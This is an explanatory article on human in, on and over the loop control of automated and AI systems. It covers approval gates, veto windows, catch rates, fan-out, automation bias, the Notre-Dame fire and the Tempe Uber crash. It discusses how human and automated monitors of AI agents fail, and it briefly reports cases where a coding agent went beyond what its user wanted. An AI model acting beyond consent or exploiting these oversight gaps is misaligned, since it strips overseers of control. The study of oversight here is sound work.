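# Human in, on or over the loop: matching human control of an AI system to environmental risk and system impact

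## What the loop is and where a person can stand in relation to it

Human in the loop, human on the loop and human over the loop are three ways of sharing control between an automated system and the people responsible for it. They differ in when a person can affect what the system does. A person in the loop can do so before each action, and a person on the loop can do so while the action is under way. A person over the loop can do so only through limits set earlier and reviews made later. The terms apply to systems as different as aircraft, trading programs and AI agents, which are AI systems that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. The choice among the three depends largely on the setting in which the system acts and the harm it can do there.

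An online shop uses software to handle refunds. When a customer writes that a $40 kettle arrived broken, the software reads the message, looks up the order, decides whether to pay and sends the money. With a human in the loop, the software prepares the refund but can't send it until a clerk approves it. With a human on the loop, the software sends the refund after ten minutes, while a clerk watches the queue and can cancel any payment she doubts. With a human over the loop, a manager caps refunds at $50 each and $2,000 a day. Nobody watches individual payments, but on Friday the manager reads the log and changes the caps if too much money went to the wrong people. If the shop removed even those powers, so that no one could approve, stop or correct a refund while the program ran, humans would be out of the loop. The clerk and the manager are both overseers, people whose job is to approve,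 watch, limit or review what a system does.

### Sensing, deciding, acting

The loop is the cycle in which a system senses the world, decides what to do and acts. The action changes the world, and the system senses again. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (Hobbs and Li, 2023) describes the loop in terms of control engineering. A controller measures an aircraft's state, such as its position and velocity, applies a rule called a control law, and sends a command, such as a change of thrust. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, has the same cycle, but the measurement is called an observation, the control law a policy and the command an action.

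Hobbs and Li, of the US Air Force Research Laboratory, place people in, on or out of this cycle. Their out-of-the-loop category is wide because it allows some initial guidance from an operator. It includes both a spacecraft whose operators set its limits this morning and will check its work tonight, and a spacecraft that nobody can reach again. A person can still correct what the machine does next only in the first case, which is a good reason to keep "over" separate from "out".

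A common four-step version of the cycle is observe, orient, decide, act. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, point out that a machine can depend on people at one step and hardly at all at another, and that it often combines functions with different degrees of independence. In their examples, a precision-guided munition moves and triggers by itself but does not choose its target, while the Samsung SGR-1 sentry gun uses motion detectors to find a target by itself but its trigger is not autonomous. Calling either weapon "autonomous" or "under human control" therefore doesn't show which of its functions depend on people.

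So anyone making a claim about human involvement has to say which decision it concerns. In the refund program, a human may be in the loop for the decision to pay but not for the earlier decision about which complaints the clerk sees. If the program discards every message it classifies as fraud, a clerk who approves each payment by hand still has no part in any refusal.

### Ten levels and four functions

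Early researchers on automation asked which jobs belong to people and which to machines. In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts published a list that credited people with improvisation, inductive reasoning and judgment, and machines with quick responses, repetitive work and doing many things at once. Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, objects that a fixed division of labour ignores changes over time. People tire, and a job that suits them at the start of a shift may not suit them under pressure at the end. A person's place in the loop can therefore change within the hour, even for the same decision. Airline pilots, for example, usually control both the aircraft's track and its height during take-off, may hand over the height to the machine in the climb, often hand over both in the cruise, and may take one of them back for the descent.

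The best-known scale of automation came from underwater robotics. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed how people at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere might control remote vehicles fitted with mechanical arms and sensors for undersea search and recovery.

 The report came out of MIT's Man-Machine Systems Lab and dealt with machines that were neither wholly manual nor wholly automatic. According to the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction*, Sheridan and Verplank proposed their levels to counter a popular notion that a system was either automated or not. In the simplified version of 1992 that Inagaki gives, the scale runs roughly as follows:

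1. The computer gives no help, and the person does everything.
2. The computer lists all the options.
3. It narrows the list to a few.
4. It recommends one option.
5. It carries out its recommendation if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always tells the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and tells the person only on request.
9. It acts, and determines for itself whether to tell the person.
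10. It decides and acts alone, without regard to the person.

Up to level 6, each step on the scale changes who chooses the action or who can prevent it, while levels 7 to 9 differ only in what the person learns afterwards. The scale also does not account for limits that people set beforehand, so a refund program with a $50 cap and one with no cap could both be at level 7.

Critics complained that the levels gave designers no guidance, though *Modeling Human–System Interaction* notes that the original report was never intended to provide any. *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020) criticizes the scale more fundamentally, calling it "mind-limiting" because a single line from human control to computer autonomy makes every gain in automation look like a loss of control. The paper puts automation and human control on separate axes and recommends that designers aim for high levels of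 both. A refund program would score well on both if it paid thousands of customers unaided but let a manager cap, search and halt the payments.

*A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) refined the scale in another way, by splitting a system's work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and carrying it out. A designer can then choose a level of automation for each function separately. The refund program acquires information when it fetches the order, analyses it when it estimates whether the complaint is genuine, selects a decision when it approves the refund, and carries the decision out when it transfers the money.

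Inagaki's examples from aviation show why the split matters. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches about 400 feet, so as not to distract the crew. This automates the acquiring function and controls what the pilots know before they decide anything. The traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which warns of other aircraft, automates much more of the analysis. It works out a manoeuvre and announces "climb, climb, climb", and the pilots are supposed to begin within five seconds. Yet Inagaki rates it at only level 4, because it cannot move the controls and pilots may disregard a warning they are sure is wrong.

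Leaving a function to people can also be risky. In 1995 the crew of a Boeing 757 near Cali, Colombia, responded immediately to a warning that they were close to the ground, but forgot to retract the speed brake they had extended earlier. Inagaki argues that a mechanism to retract the brake automatically could have prevented the crash. Such a mechanism would automate one small part of carrying out the decision to climb, while leaving the decision itself to the pilots.

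### The break between approval and veto

Baum and Laux (2026) argue in *Constitutive vs. Corrective* that the step from level 5 to level 6 is a change of kind, not just a small increase in automation. At level 5 the computer acts if the person approves, but at level 6 it acts unless the person vetoes in time. Baum and Laux call the approval a gate and the veto a switch.

Baum, of the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, and Laux, of the Oxford Internet Institute, define the terms by cause and effect. A person is in the loop of a decision process if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process produces its output by default, meaning when nobody outside the process steps in, but the person can intervene to prevent, change or override it. Baum and Laux propose these definitions because different disciplines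 now use the terms, which have an especially long history in the debate on autonomous weapons, for different things. "Human in the loop" can mean an annotator who labels training examples for a learning system, or a manager who could in theory overrule a hiring recommendation. No experiment could prove such definitions right, so their value depends on whether they distinguish cases that looser language confuses.

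It handles a common office case well. Suppose the refund clerk's screen shows two buttons, "approve" and "reject", and she goes to lunch. If unanswered requests lapse after ten minutes, the program is at level 5 and she is in the loop. If the program pays them instead, it is at level 6 and she is on the loop, even though the buttons are the same. Changing one line in a settings file can move her from one role to the other. When complaints arrive faster than she can read them, customers wait for their money at level 5, while at level 6 the program pays refunds on complaints she hasn't read.

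A clerk who checks a payment, finds nothing wrong and lets it through is in the loop if the payment needed her sign-off, however routine the click. If it didn't, Baum and Laux hold that her silence made no causal difference to that payment, though she would have stopped a bad one, which is much of the value of watching. When she does cancel a payment, she is necessary for that result but still not for the process. A single intervention therefore doesn't show which pattern a system follows, and one has to ask what the system would have done without her.

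The test also works with the roles reversed. An F-16 pilot flies the aircraft, while the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System monitors its path and takes the controls when a crash is imminent. This makes the person the necessary link and the software the corrective one. Hobbs and Li report that the system, which entered the fleet in 2014, is credited with saving 13 pilots in 12 aircraft.

A person's causal position does not guarantee good judgment. A clerk who approves four hundred refunds a day without reading them is in the loop by definition, but Baum and Laux deny that she provides oversight. They reserve the term "human overseer" for someone prepared and equipped to monitor a system and intervene, and they treat this role as a special case of being on the loop. Their usage is narrower than the ordinary one, which also covers people who approve decisions.

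Baum and Laux divide the on-the-loop role by time and have no separate category for a human over the loop. A synchronous overseer can intervene before the output takes effect, an asynchronous one reviews results later and alters the system's future behaviour, and an anticipatory one sets constraints before the system operates. Human over the loop combines the anticipatory and asynchronous roles, although some documents use the phrase for real-time monitoring. Whether a person is on the loop depends on whether they can still stop an output from taking effect, not on how long ago the system produced it. If the shop's bank sends the day's refunds at seven in the evening, a manager who can strike out entries at six is on the loop, even though the program made its decisions hours earlier. If the bank had sent the money at noon, the manager could only change how the program handles future refunds.

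### One driver, several roles

Baum and Laux use the example of an automated car to show that one person can hold several of these positions at once. The car prompts the driver to confirm each lane change and stays in its lane if she ignores the prompt, so she is in the loop for lane changes. She is also in the loop for the destination, which the car cannot set or change without her.

The car chooses its own route to that destination and may turn off the motorway to avoid a traffic jam. The driver is on the loop for routing, because she can overrule the detour but the car takes it if she says nothing.

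Emergency braking happens too fast for a driver to correct, so even if she is watching the road, she is not on the loop for that decision in any useful sense. But if she can adjust the system's sensitivity or the distance at which it triggers, she shapes the braking in advance, which Baum and Laux count as anticipatory control. She is over the loop, provided she can see how the brakes behave and revise her settings. They add that a choice nobody can revisit during the system's life is merely design. If the driver has no such settings, she is out of the loop for braking, even if the manufacturer can still change the thresholds through an update and so remains over it.

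The phrase "a human in the loop" in a sales brochure would accurately describe the lane changes but not the brakes. The quickest way to tell the patterns apart is to ask, for each decision, what happens if the person does nothing.

| Pattern | If the person does nothing | In the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | The action does not happen. | The refund waits for the clerk. |
| On the loop | The action happens, though the person had time to stop or change it. | The refund goes out after ten minutes. |
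| Over the loop | The system keeps acting within the limits that people last set, and an error can recur until someone reviews the results. | Refunds of up to $50 go out under last week's caps. |
| Out of the loop | The action happens, and no one could have stopped or corrected it while the system ran. | Refunds go out, and neither clerk nor manager can intervene. |

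## Human in the loop: the system waits for approval

A system with a human in the loop usually has to wait for a person's approval, but that person may still approve a harmful request. Whether she rejects it depends on what she can see, how much time she has, how many requests she has to review and whether she judges each one independently.

### What approval requires

Suppose the refund program asks a clerk to approve $40 for a broken kettle. The program must stop before it sends the money, so that she can still prevent the payment. She needs enough information to tell a good claim from a bad one, such as the customer's message and the order history, and enough time to read it. She also needs the authority to refuse, which she lacks in practice if her manager treats every refusal as a delay she has to explain. If she is at lunch and doesn't respond, the program must default to an outcome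 that does no harm.

These are mostly facts about the shop, but *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) also cites a list of requirements for the person, from Sterz and colleagues (2024). She must understand the system, have the self-control to act on her judgment, have the power to intervene effectively, and want what the oversight is meant to achieve.

For many actions, the safe default when nobody answers is to do nothing. Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, runs commands on a programmer's computer. In one mode, an automated checker reviews the commands, and the agent stops and asks the user after the checker blocks three actions in a row or twenty in total. If the agent has no way to ask, the software ends the process, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*.

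For a fire alarm, inaction is the dangerous outcome. In April 2019 the detection system at Notre-Dame cathedral in Paris picked up a fire in the attic. French alarms never call the fire brigade automatically, because the authorities want to avoid false callouts, so a person had to decide whether to call. According to Chiodo and colleagues, the monitoring office received the message "fire" without an exact location. The employee on duty, unsupervised on the third day of the job, phoned a guard, who climbed for six minutes but went to the attic of the building next door. The employee then rang a manager, who didn't answer at first. More than 30 minutes passed between the first detection and the call to the brigade.

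The employee lacked information, training and support, and the default of waiting for approval made each of those gaps worse because the fire spread while people checked. An alarm that called the brigade unless someone cancelled within a few minutes would have put the human on the loop, but it would also have caused more false callouts.

### The workload of approving everything

The number of reviewers needed at any moment equals the number of requests per minute multiplied by the minutes per review. Grab, a ride-hailing company based in Singapore, makes over 5,000 trip allocations every minute, according to the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* from Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission. If each review took 30 seconds, at least 2,500 people would have to be reviewing allocations at once, and Grab would need more because requests bunch together and reviewers take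 breaks. If the rate held all day, three eight-hour shifts would need 7,500 people. Cutting each review to ten seconds would still occupy more than 800 people at a time.

Grab decided against having people review each allocation because it judged that they could not handle the volume in time, and that a poor allocation often does little or no harm to life. The company calls this human-out-of-the-loop, but it also reviews the model continuously, which places its staff over the loop if they can change how the model behaves. Suade Labs, which appears in the same guidance and makes software that prepares regulatory reports for banks, chose human approval because its results take expert knowledge to interpret and a mistake could be expensive for the customer.

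Workload also matters at a much smaller scale. A clerk who approves 400 refunds in an eight-hour day has 72 seconds for each, if she does nothing else. If a proper check takes three minutes, she can check only 160 refunds. She can leave the other 240 until the next day or check all 400 less carefully. Customers will complain about the delay by the afternoon, but the weaker checks may go unnoticed until somebody counts the fraudulent claims.

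### How many harmful actions the approver catches

The catch rate, written c, is the share of harmful actions that the overseer notices and prevents. If a system makes N requests and a fraction p of them are harmful, N × p × (1 − c) harmful actions get through. For example, if a clerk with a catch rate of 60% reviews 10,000 refund requests, 2% of them fraudulent, the clerk stops 120 frauds and lets 80 through.

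The approval rate is easier to measure, but it can't replace the catch rate. If two clerks each receive 1,000 requests, ten of them fraudulent, and each reject 30, both have an approval rate of 97%. But if one rejects all ten frauds and the other rejects none, their catch rates are 100% and zero. To measure the catch rate, someone has to know which requests were harmful, either by investigating afterwards or by planting harmful requests.

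The clerk's catch rate can fall as the system gets better. Suppose the shop improves its program until only 1% of the 10,000 requests are fraudulent. The clerk now reads long runs of honest claims, so she begins to skim, and her catch rate drops from 60% to 20%. She misses 80 of the 100 frauds, as many as before. A shop that assumed a constant 60% catch rate would have expected her to miss only 40. These numbers are invented, and a real clerk's attention might drop less.

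False alarms can wear a reviewer down too. In April 2025 two men allegedly carried firearms through the AI security scanners at the Melbourne Cricket Ground, where staff search anyone the scanners flag. Chiodo and colleagues suggest that the searchers may have been tired and lost faith in a scanner that kept flagging unarmed people. This is plausible, because if five of 50,000 spectators carried weapons, and a scanner flagged all five along with 4% of everyone else, only about one search in 400 would find a weapon. Unlike the refund clerk, who is more likely to trust the machine too much, a person in that position is likely to trust it too little.

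### Independent judgment and signing off

An approver adds most when she can notice what the machine missed. Baum and Laux test for this by asking whether she could have reached the same judgment by independent means. A radiologist who examines a mammogram and the patient's history can do so, even if software has already marked the suspicious areas. An intensive-care doctor who has long worked with an early-warning system may have come to assess risk as the system does, even when she overrides it. Approvers can meet the test to different degrees, but it points to a weakness of approval screens. If the refund clerk sees only the program's own summary of a complaint, she can judge whether the summary sounds plausible but not whether it is true.

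Rubber-stamping, in which the person approves without forming any judgment, is at the far end of that range. Such an approval may still satisfy the wording of Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data-protection law, which restricts decisions made solely by machines. A subtler failure is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other available information contradicts it.

Baum and Laux cite Green and Chen (2019) as evidence that a risk score can alter, and sometimes worsen, the decisions of people who formally have the final say. In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen had online workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk use a risk score to make predictions about pretrial release and lending, and varied how they presented the score and structured the task. Some variations improved the predictions, but under all of them participants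 could not judge their own accuracy or the score's, and did not rely on the score more when it was more accurate. They also showed bias in how they responded to it. Because the participants were not judges or loan officers, the study is better evidence about how people use risk scores than about the error rate in any court.

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2024) tested automation bias on a much larger and more varied group. They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, with advice from either an AI system or a person. The task reflects their interest in national security, where people may have to approve military targets on a machine's advice. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust the algorithm. Automation bias appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among those with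 the most. An organisation therefore can't assume that its approvers all err in the same direction. The participants were members of the public, though, and trained operators may behave differently.

Both experiments concern people who receive advice. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, asked more broadly whether a human and an AI system do better together than either does alone. Their meta-analysis pooled 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). The losses were in decision-making tasks, and combinations did significantly better in tasks that involved creating content. The combination outperformed the better partner when that partner was the human, but did worse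 when it was the AI.

Approval can still be useful despite this result, because average accuracy and the catch rate measure different things. A clerk who wrongly refuses fifty honest $40 claims but stops one fraudulent claim for $5,000 has lowered the refund program's accuracy and saved the shop money. But the result undermines the assumption that adding a person to a good system can only help, because many of the person's corrections will be mistakes if the system is right more often than they are.

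### How much the person can change

A clerk who can only approve or reject has less influence than one who can edit the amount, and a clerk who can question the program before it proposes anything has more influence than either. Chiodo and colleagues classify these differences using the oracle machine, an imaginary computer from the theory of computation that can pause, ask an outside source a question and continue with the answer. In their version the outside source is a person. A question counts as a "real query" only if different answers can lead to different outputs, and the power to stop the machine altogether doesn't count.

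They distinguish three classes of set-up, and illustrate them with a route planner:

- **Trivial monitoring** involves no real queries. The planner shows one route, and the driver takes it or ignores it.
- **Endpoint action** involves exactly one, and the answer is the output. The planner offers the fastest route, the most economical and some others, and the driver picks one.
- **Involved interaction** involves more than one real query, with no limit fixed in advance. The driver says that she wants to visit her sibling, the planner asks when she is going and what she needs to bring, and the exchange may end in a suggestion to take the train.

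In the paper's borrowed mathematical terms, a machine under trivial monitoring computes a total function, meaning its answer doesn't depend on the human. Endpoint action corresponds to a many-one reduction, in which the machine converts its whole problem into a single question for the person. Involved interaction corresponds to a Turing reduction, in which the machine can ask the person multiple questions. A Turing reduction can solve more problems with the same person to consult.

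The paper associates trivial monitoring with humans on the loop. Under Baum and Laux's causal test, however, a person is in the loop if the system must wait for her approval, even if she can only say yes or no. The two classifications measure different things, and comparing them shows how a person can be indispensable to a process and still have no influence on what it proposes.

Chiodo and colleagues argue that involved interaction has the greatest potential for safety, because the person sees intermediate steps and can correct them before the final output. They base this on the structure of the interaction and don't measure how often people catch errors in the three classes. They also describe drawbacks. Long exchanges tire people, and many small contributions can hide that none of them changed much. The more often a process depends on human answers, the harder it becomes to predict or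 explain. Formally equivalent designs can also differ in usability. Twenty yes-or-no questions carry the same information as one choice from a menu of 2<sup>20</sup> options, but no one could read a menu with more than a million entries.

The number of questions a person is asked does not prove that they influence the result. A designer can ask them something the machine could work out, such as one plus one, or ask for a real judgment and then ignore it. An auditor would have to check whether different answers ever led to different results.

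### Permission requests in AI coding agents

The coding agent Claude Code used to ask by default for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and described "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention. Gomes and McPeak, in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, describe the same habit from their work on Cursor, a rival coding tool. Both companies were presenting automated review as an alternative, so they had a reason to stress the problem.

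Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reported a later approval rate of 97%, but users rejected 39% of proposals when the agent proposed a whole plan. A plan gives the user something to redirect, which brings the exchange closer to involved interaction and may be why people engage with it. But plans may also deserve rejection more often, or invite disagreements of taste that routine commands do not. As the example of the two imaginary clerks showed, neither percentage measures how many harmful actions people catch.

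Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research vendor for what appeared to be a coding study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. An automated checker blocked 937 (89%) of the same commands.

The testers refused about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This fits the idea that repetition lowers the catch rate, but part of the drop may have occurred because people who click quickly were more likely to reach 50 prompts.

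The published counts also show that the testers would have added little to the checker. It blocked 800 commands that the testers approved, and they refused six that it let through. Together they would have stopped 943 commands, against 937 for the checker alone. If the testers' refusals had been unrelated to the checker's, they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands it missed. Six is a small number, but it suggests that a person and a machine can overlook the same things, so multiplying their miss rates together may underestimate how often both miss a command.

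Anthropic ran this study to support a change to its own product. The testers were not protecting their own code, and a developer whose files are at stake might look harder. The planted commands were also clear-cut. Anthropic found that its checker missed about nine (17%) of an earlier set of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses it examined, the checker had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. Human approval has an advantage here, provided the user reads the prompt, because she knows what she meant by "clean up the PR" (a request to tidy a proposed code change), while a checker has to infer it.

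According to Anthropic, as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had already written a rule that let certain commands run without approval, and 25% of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off. A product that asks for approval by default can therefore have many users who are no longer in the loop.

Experienced users supervise the agent differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions approved everything automatically in roughly 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Yet more experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work between the user's messages), compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which would put experienced users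 on the loop. The interruptions suggest that some of them were still paying attention. But people who stay for 750 sessions may have differed from the start from those who left, and an interruption may only add a missing detail or stop a slow task. The figures don't show whether experienced users caught more harmful actions.

Step-by-step approval seems to become less common as work gets harder. On Anthropic's public interface for developers, 87% of agent actions in the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% in highly complex ones. One of Anthropic's explanations is that approval becomes less practical as the number of steps grows. Claude made these classifications and could not see reviews outside the data.

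### Whether better conditions can raise the catch rate

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) surveys 41 policies that rely on people to oversee algorithms in government. Green argues that people are unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He also argues that the policies do harm, because the promise of a human check makes a flawed algorithm look acceptable and lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for it. He would instead require an agency, before adopting an algorithm, to justify using it at all and to show evidence that the proposed oversight works. Chiodo and colleagues connect Green's argument with Elish (2019), who calls the person in such a system a "moral crumple zone" because that person absorbs the blame for a failure, as the front of a car absorbs a collision.

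Defenders of approval reply that the failures come from bad working conditions, which organisations can change. Chiodo and colleagues similarly attribute most failures to poor integration between person and machine. They sort the causes into five groups: the AI components, the workflow, the interface, the human, and outside circumstances such as unreasonable laws. Notre-Dame's alarm had problems in several of these groups, and a more attentive employee would still not have known where the fire was. The cases are well chosen to show how "human error" can hide a design fault, but because they are all failures, they can't show how often a well-designed approval step succeeds.

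Reducing the workload is the most obvious remedy. Claude Code's auto mode lets the agent read files and edit those inside the project without a separate check, since the user can review and undo the edits later. It reserves checks for actions that could do more damage. Fewer prompts might have prevented the later decline in how many dangerous commands the testers in Anthropic's study caught, but even early in their sessions they missed about 83% of them, too many for their approval to be a reliable safeguard.

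A short introductory course on AI could conceivably make some approvers trust the system too readily, because Horowitz and Kahn found automation bias among people with a little knowledge of AI. However, their study compared different people at one time and didn't train anyone. Practice on planted errors, with quick feedback, would address the problem more directly, but tests would have to show that people also got better at catching errors they hadn't practised on.

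Changes to the interface can help, as some of Green and Chen's variations did, though none taught participants when to trust the score. Baum and Laux recommend designs that expose disagreements between the person's judgment and an independent benchmark. The design of Anthropic's automated checker suggests another option. The checker receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations can't sway it toward a bad decision. When Anthropic included the explanations and the results of earlier actions, the checker did worse. A refund screen could likewise show the customer's message first, and the program's recommendation only after the clerk has recorded her own view. People may not respond as the checker did, but a shop could test the idea cheaply with planted refund claims.

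The evidence for the reply is thus weaker than the evidence for the problem. Anthropic still advises users to personally review high-stakes changes to live systems. A developer examining one important change may well catch far more than a tester facing a fiftieth routine prompt, though Anthropic's study didn't measure how much more.

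## Human on the loop: the system acts unless someone stops it

A system with a human on the loop acts by default, so its supervisor has to notice a problem and step in before the action takes full effect. Experienced Claude Code users work this way when they let the agent run and interrupt it occasionally, as do crews who watch air-defence weapons such as Patriot and Phalanx in their automatic modes. On-the-loop control suits systems that act too often or too fast for a person to approve each action, but it makes inattention more dangerous because the system acts even when the supervisor isn't watching.

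### Four steps before a deadline

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides supervision into four steps: monitor, assess risk, decide and intervene. In one of their examples, a radiologist watches the output of an AI tool that looks for bleeding in head scans. She notices a false result, judges that it endangers the patient, decides to override it and changes the report.

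Each step can fail for its own reasons. The radiologist can't notice a sign in time if the software hides it or shows it too late. She may also see a sign but misread it. She may understand the problem but lack the authority, skill or will to act. Or she may be ready to act when no available action would help.

The four steps also take time. Gaube and colleagues point out that a short gap between a warning sign and the failure limits what an overseer can do. As a formula, supervision can prevent a particular harm only if

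time to notice + time to understand + time to decide + time to intervene < intervention window.

The time available to intervene runs from the first sign of trouble, even if the overseer is looking elsewhere, to the last moment when an intervention would still work. For a car, that moment comes before the collision, because braking takes time.

Suppose the refund program sends each payment after ten minutes, and the clerk checks the queue every four. A fraudulent claim may wait four minutes before she sees it. If she then needs three minutes to compare it with the order history, one to decide and half a minute to cancel, she finishes after eight and a half minutes at worst, ninety seconds before the payment would go out.

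Suppose a gang submits six fraudulent claims at the same moment. The clerk cancels the first after eight and a half minutes, but she wouldn't finish the second until minute 13, and by then the program has paid the other five. She worked as fast as before, and the window for each payment was just as long. A button that paused all refunds would have stopped the other five payments, provided she pressed it as soon as she recognised the first fraud.

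The catch rate depends on how many frauds the clerk notices and how many of those she cancels in time. If she notices half of all frauds and cancels 90% of those in time, she catches 45%. A longer delay before payment would help her catch the frauds she is slow to cancel, but not those she never notices.

### How many systems one person can supervise

Robotics researchers call the number of machines that one person can run at once the fan-out. Olsen and Goodrich (2003), in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*, calculate it from two quantities. Neglect time is how long a robot can go without attention before its performance drops below an acceptable level. Interaction effort is, roughly, the time a person needs to deal with it. Then

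fan-out = (interaction effort + neglect time) ÷ interaction effort.

If a delivery robot needs 20 seconds of attention and then runs alone for 100 seconds, the fan-out is 120 ÷ 20, or six robots. An ordinary car has almost no neglect time, so its fan-out is close to one.

The formula overestimates the fan-out if the designer measures the 20-second interaction time with a single robot. Olsen and Wood (2004), in *Fan-out*, split interaction time into working out which robot needs help, recalling what it was doing, solving its problem and giving the command. The first two tasks take longer as the fleet grows. If they raise the interaction time from 20 to 30 seconds, the fan-out drops from 6 to 4.3.

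Olsen and Wood also found that they had overestimated neglect time when they measured it without a user. In their simulated search tasks, people redirected robots that were heading for a dead end, and gave robots short errands because they didn't trust them with long ones. The researchers instead used activity time, the time a robot makes progress before it stalls or receives a new command, and divided it by interaction time.

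Estimates of how many robots one person can supervise are often near ten, even for different kinds of robots. According to *Crowdsourcing Swarm Manipulation Experiments* (2014), Olsen and Wood's users gained little from more than about eight robots, though some other tasks show no such plateau. *From Warfighting Needs to Robot Actuation* (2023) cites earlier work that put the number at eight to twelve. *FleetScape* (2026), a study of a mixed-reality display for supervising drones, used the same reasoning to choose its fleet size. Each drone needed attention about every 263 seconds. Half of these interactions were launches that took about five seconds, and the rest were manual control or route changes that took 38 to 51 seconds. Those times imply that one person could supervise roughly nine to twelve drones. The similar estimates may reflect the robots more than a fixed human limit, since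 a drone that ran twice as long unaided would nearly double the figure.

A low average workload can also hide queues. *Reverse to Advance* (2026) uses times measured on a single robot to estimate how busy one operator would be with ten robots learning manual tasks. Its estimates range from 8.5% of the time for a disk task to 30.8% for a test-tube task, but the paper warns that these averages put no limit on simultaneous alerts or waiting times. In the test-tube task, each robot needs help about 3% of the time. If the robots run into trouble independently, then about a quarter of the time when one calls for help, at least one of the other nine will also need it, even though the operator is idle for more than two-thirds of the shift.

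A robot holding a test tube can usually pause until the operator is free, but a car in moving traffic may not be able to. Problems in different cars may also be correlated, because one storm can disrupt a whole fleet. Wijesoma, Acosta Calderon and colleagues (2010), in *On the Redefinition of Fan Out Metric for Human Robot Interactions*, object that the standard formula also assumes ideal conditions, in which the operator moves from one robot to the next and false alarms take up none of her time. Gaube and colleagues warn that real-time oversight may not be feasible for systems made of many interacting AI agents.

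Fan-out is better evidence of how much work a fleet can do than of how safely one person can supervise it. A supervisor can see that a stalled robot needs help, but a system that does the wrong thing without stopping may look productive, so she has to notice the error herself.

### Why watching is hard

Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained why people find this so difficult. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. Designers who consider operators unreliable automate as much as they can and leave operators the tasks they can't work out how to automate, which usually include watching the machine and taking over when it fails. Operators are then left with the hardest part of the job and get less practice at it.

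The first difficulty is keeping the watcher's attention. Bainbridge, citing vigilance experiments from around 1950, wrote that even a highly motivated person can't keep an effective watch for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. The problem gets worse as the system improves, because the watcher has fewer reasons to look.

Operators' skills also fade. An experienced operator can change a plant's output smoothly with a few adjustments, but after months of monitoring she may make it swing above and below the target, as an inexperienced operator would. She will also have to take over when something is wrong, which requires more skill than running the plant on an ordinary day.

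She also needs to know what the plant has been doing, knowledge that researchers call situation awareness. Bainbridge noted that operators of manually controlled plants might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone who responds to a sudden alarm has had no such preparation. Researchers call the drop in performance caused by lost awareness or lost skill the out-of-the-loop performance problem. The name is confusing here, because the operator with this problem is usually on the loop. She has the power to intervene but no longer follows events well enough to use it.

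Bainbridge argued mostly from industrial experience and earlier studies, but later experiments support the main point. *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation* (Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues, 2014) pooled 18 experiments and found that more automation improved performance and reduced workload while the system worked, but people coped worse when it failed. This problem was most likely where automation moved from analysing information to selecting the action. In the shop, this would mean moving from software that highlights suspicious claims to software that decides which claims to pay. A trial without failures would therefore show the benefits of the second design but not how much worse people cope when it fails.

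### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo driven by Uber's experimental self-driving software killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. An operator sat at the wheel to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The US National Transportation Safety Board reconstructed the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

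| Seconds before impact | Software | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | It drives at about 44 mph. | She looks down towards her phone. |
| 5.6 | Radar detects the pedestrian about 350 feet ahead. The software classifies her as a vehicle. | She is still looking down. |
| 5.2 | It reclassifies her as an unknown, stationary object. | She is still looking down. |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | It switches between "vehicle" and "other", and discards her earlier positions at each switch. | She is still looking down. From 3.9 seconds, an attentive driver would have had the pedestrian in view. |
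| 2.6 | It classifies her as a bicycle, first as stationary and then as travelling along the next lane. | She is still looking down. |
| 1.5 | It detects an unknown object partly in its lane and plans to steer around it. | She is still looking down. |
| 1.2 | It predicts a collision and can no longer steer around her. It holds back the brakes for one second and gives no alert. | She looks up about 1 second before impact. |
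| 0.2 | It sounds an alert and plans to slow down gradually. | She is looking at the road. |
| 0.02 | The car is travelling at 39 mph. | She turns the wheel. |

The operator braked 0.7 seconds after the impact.

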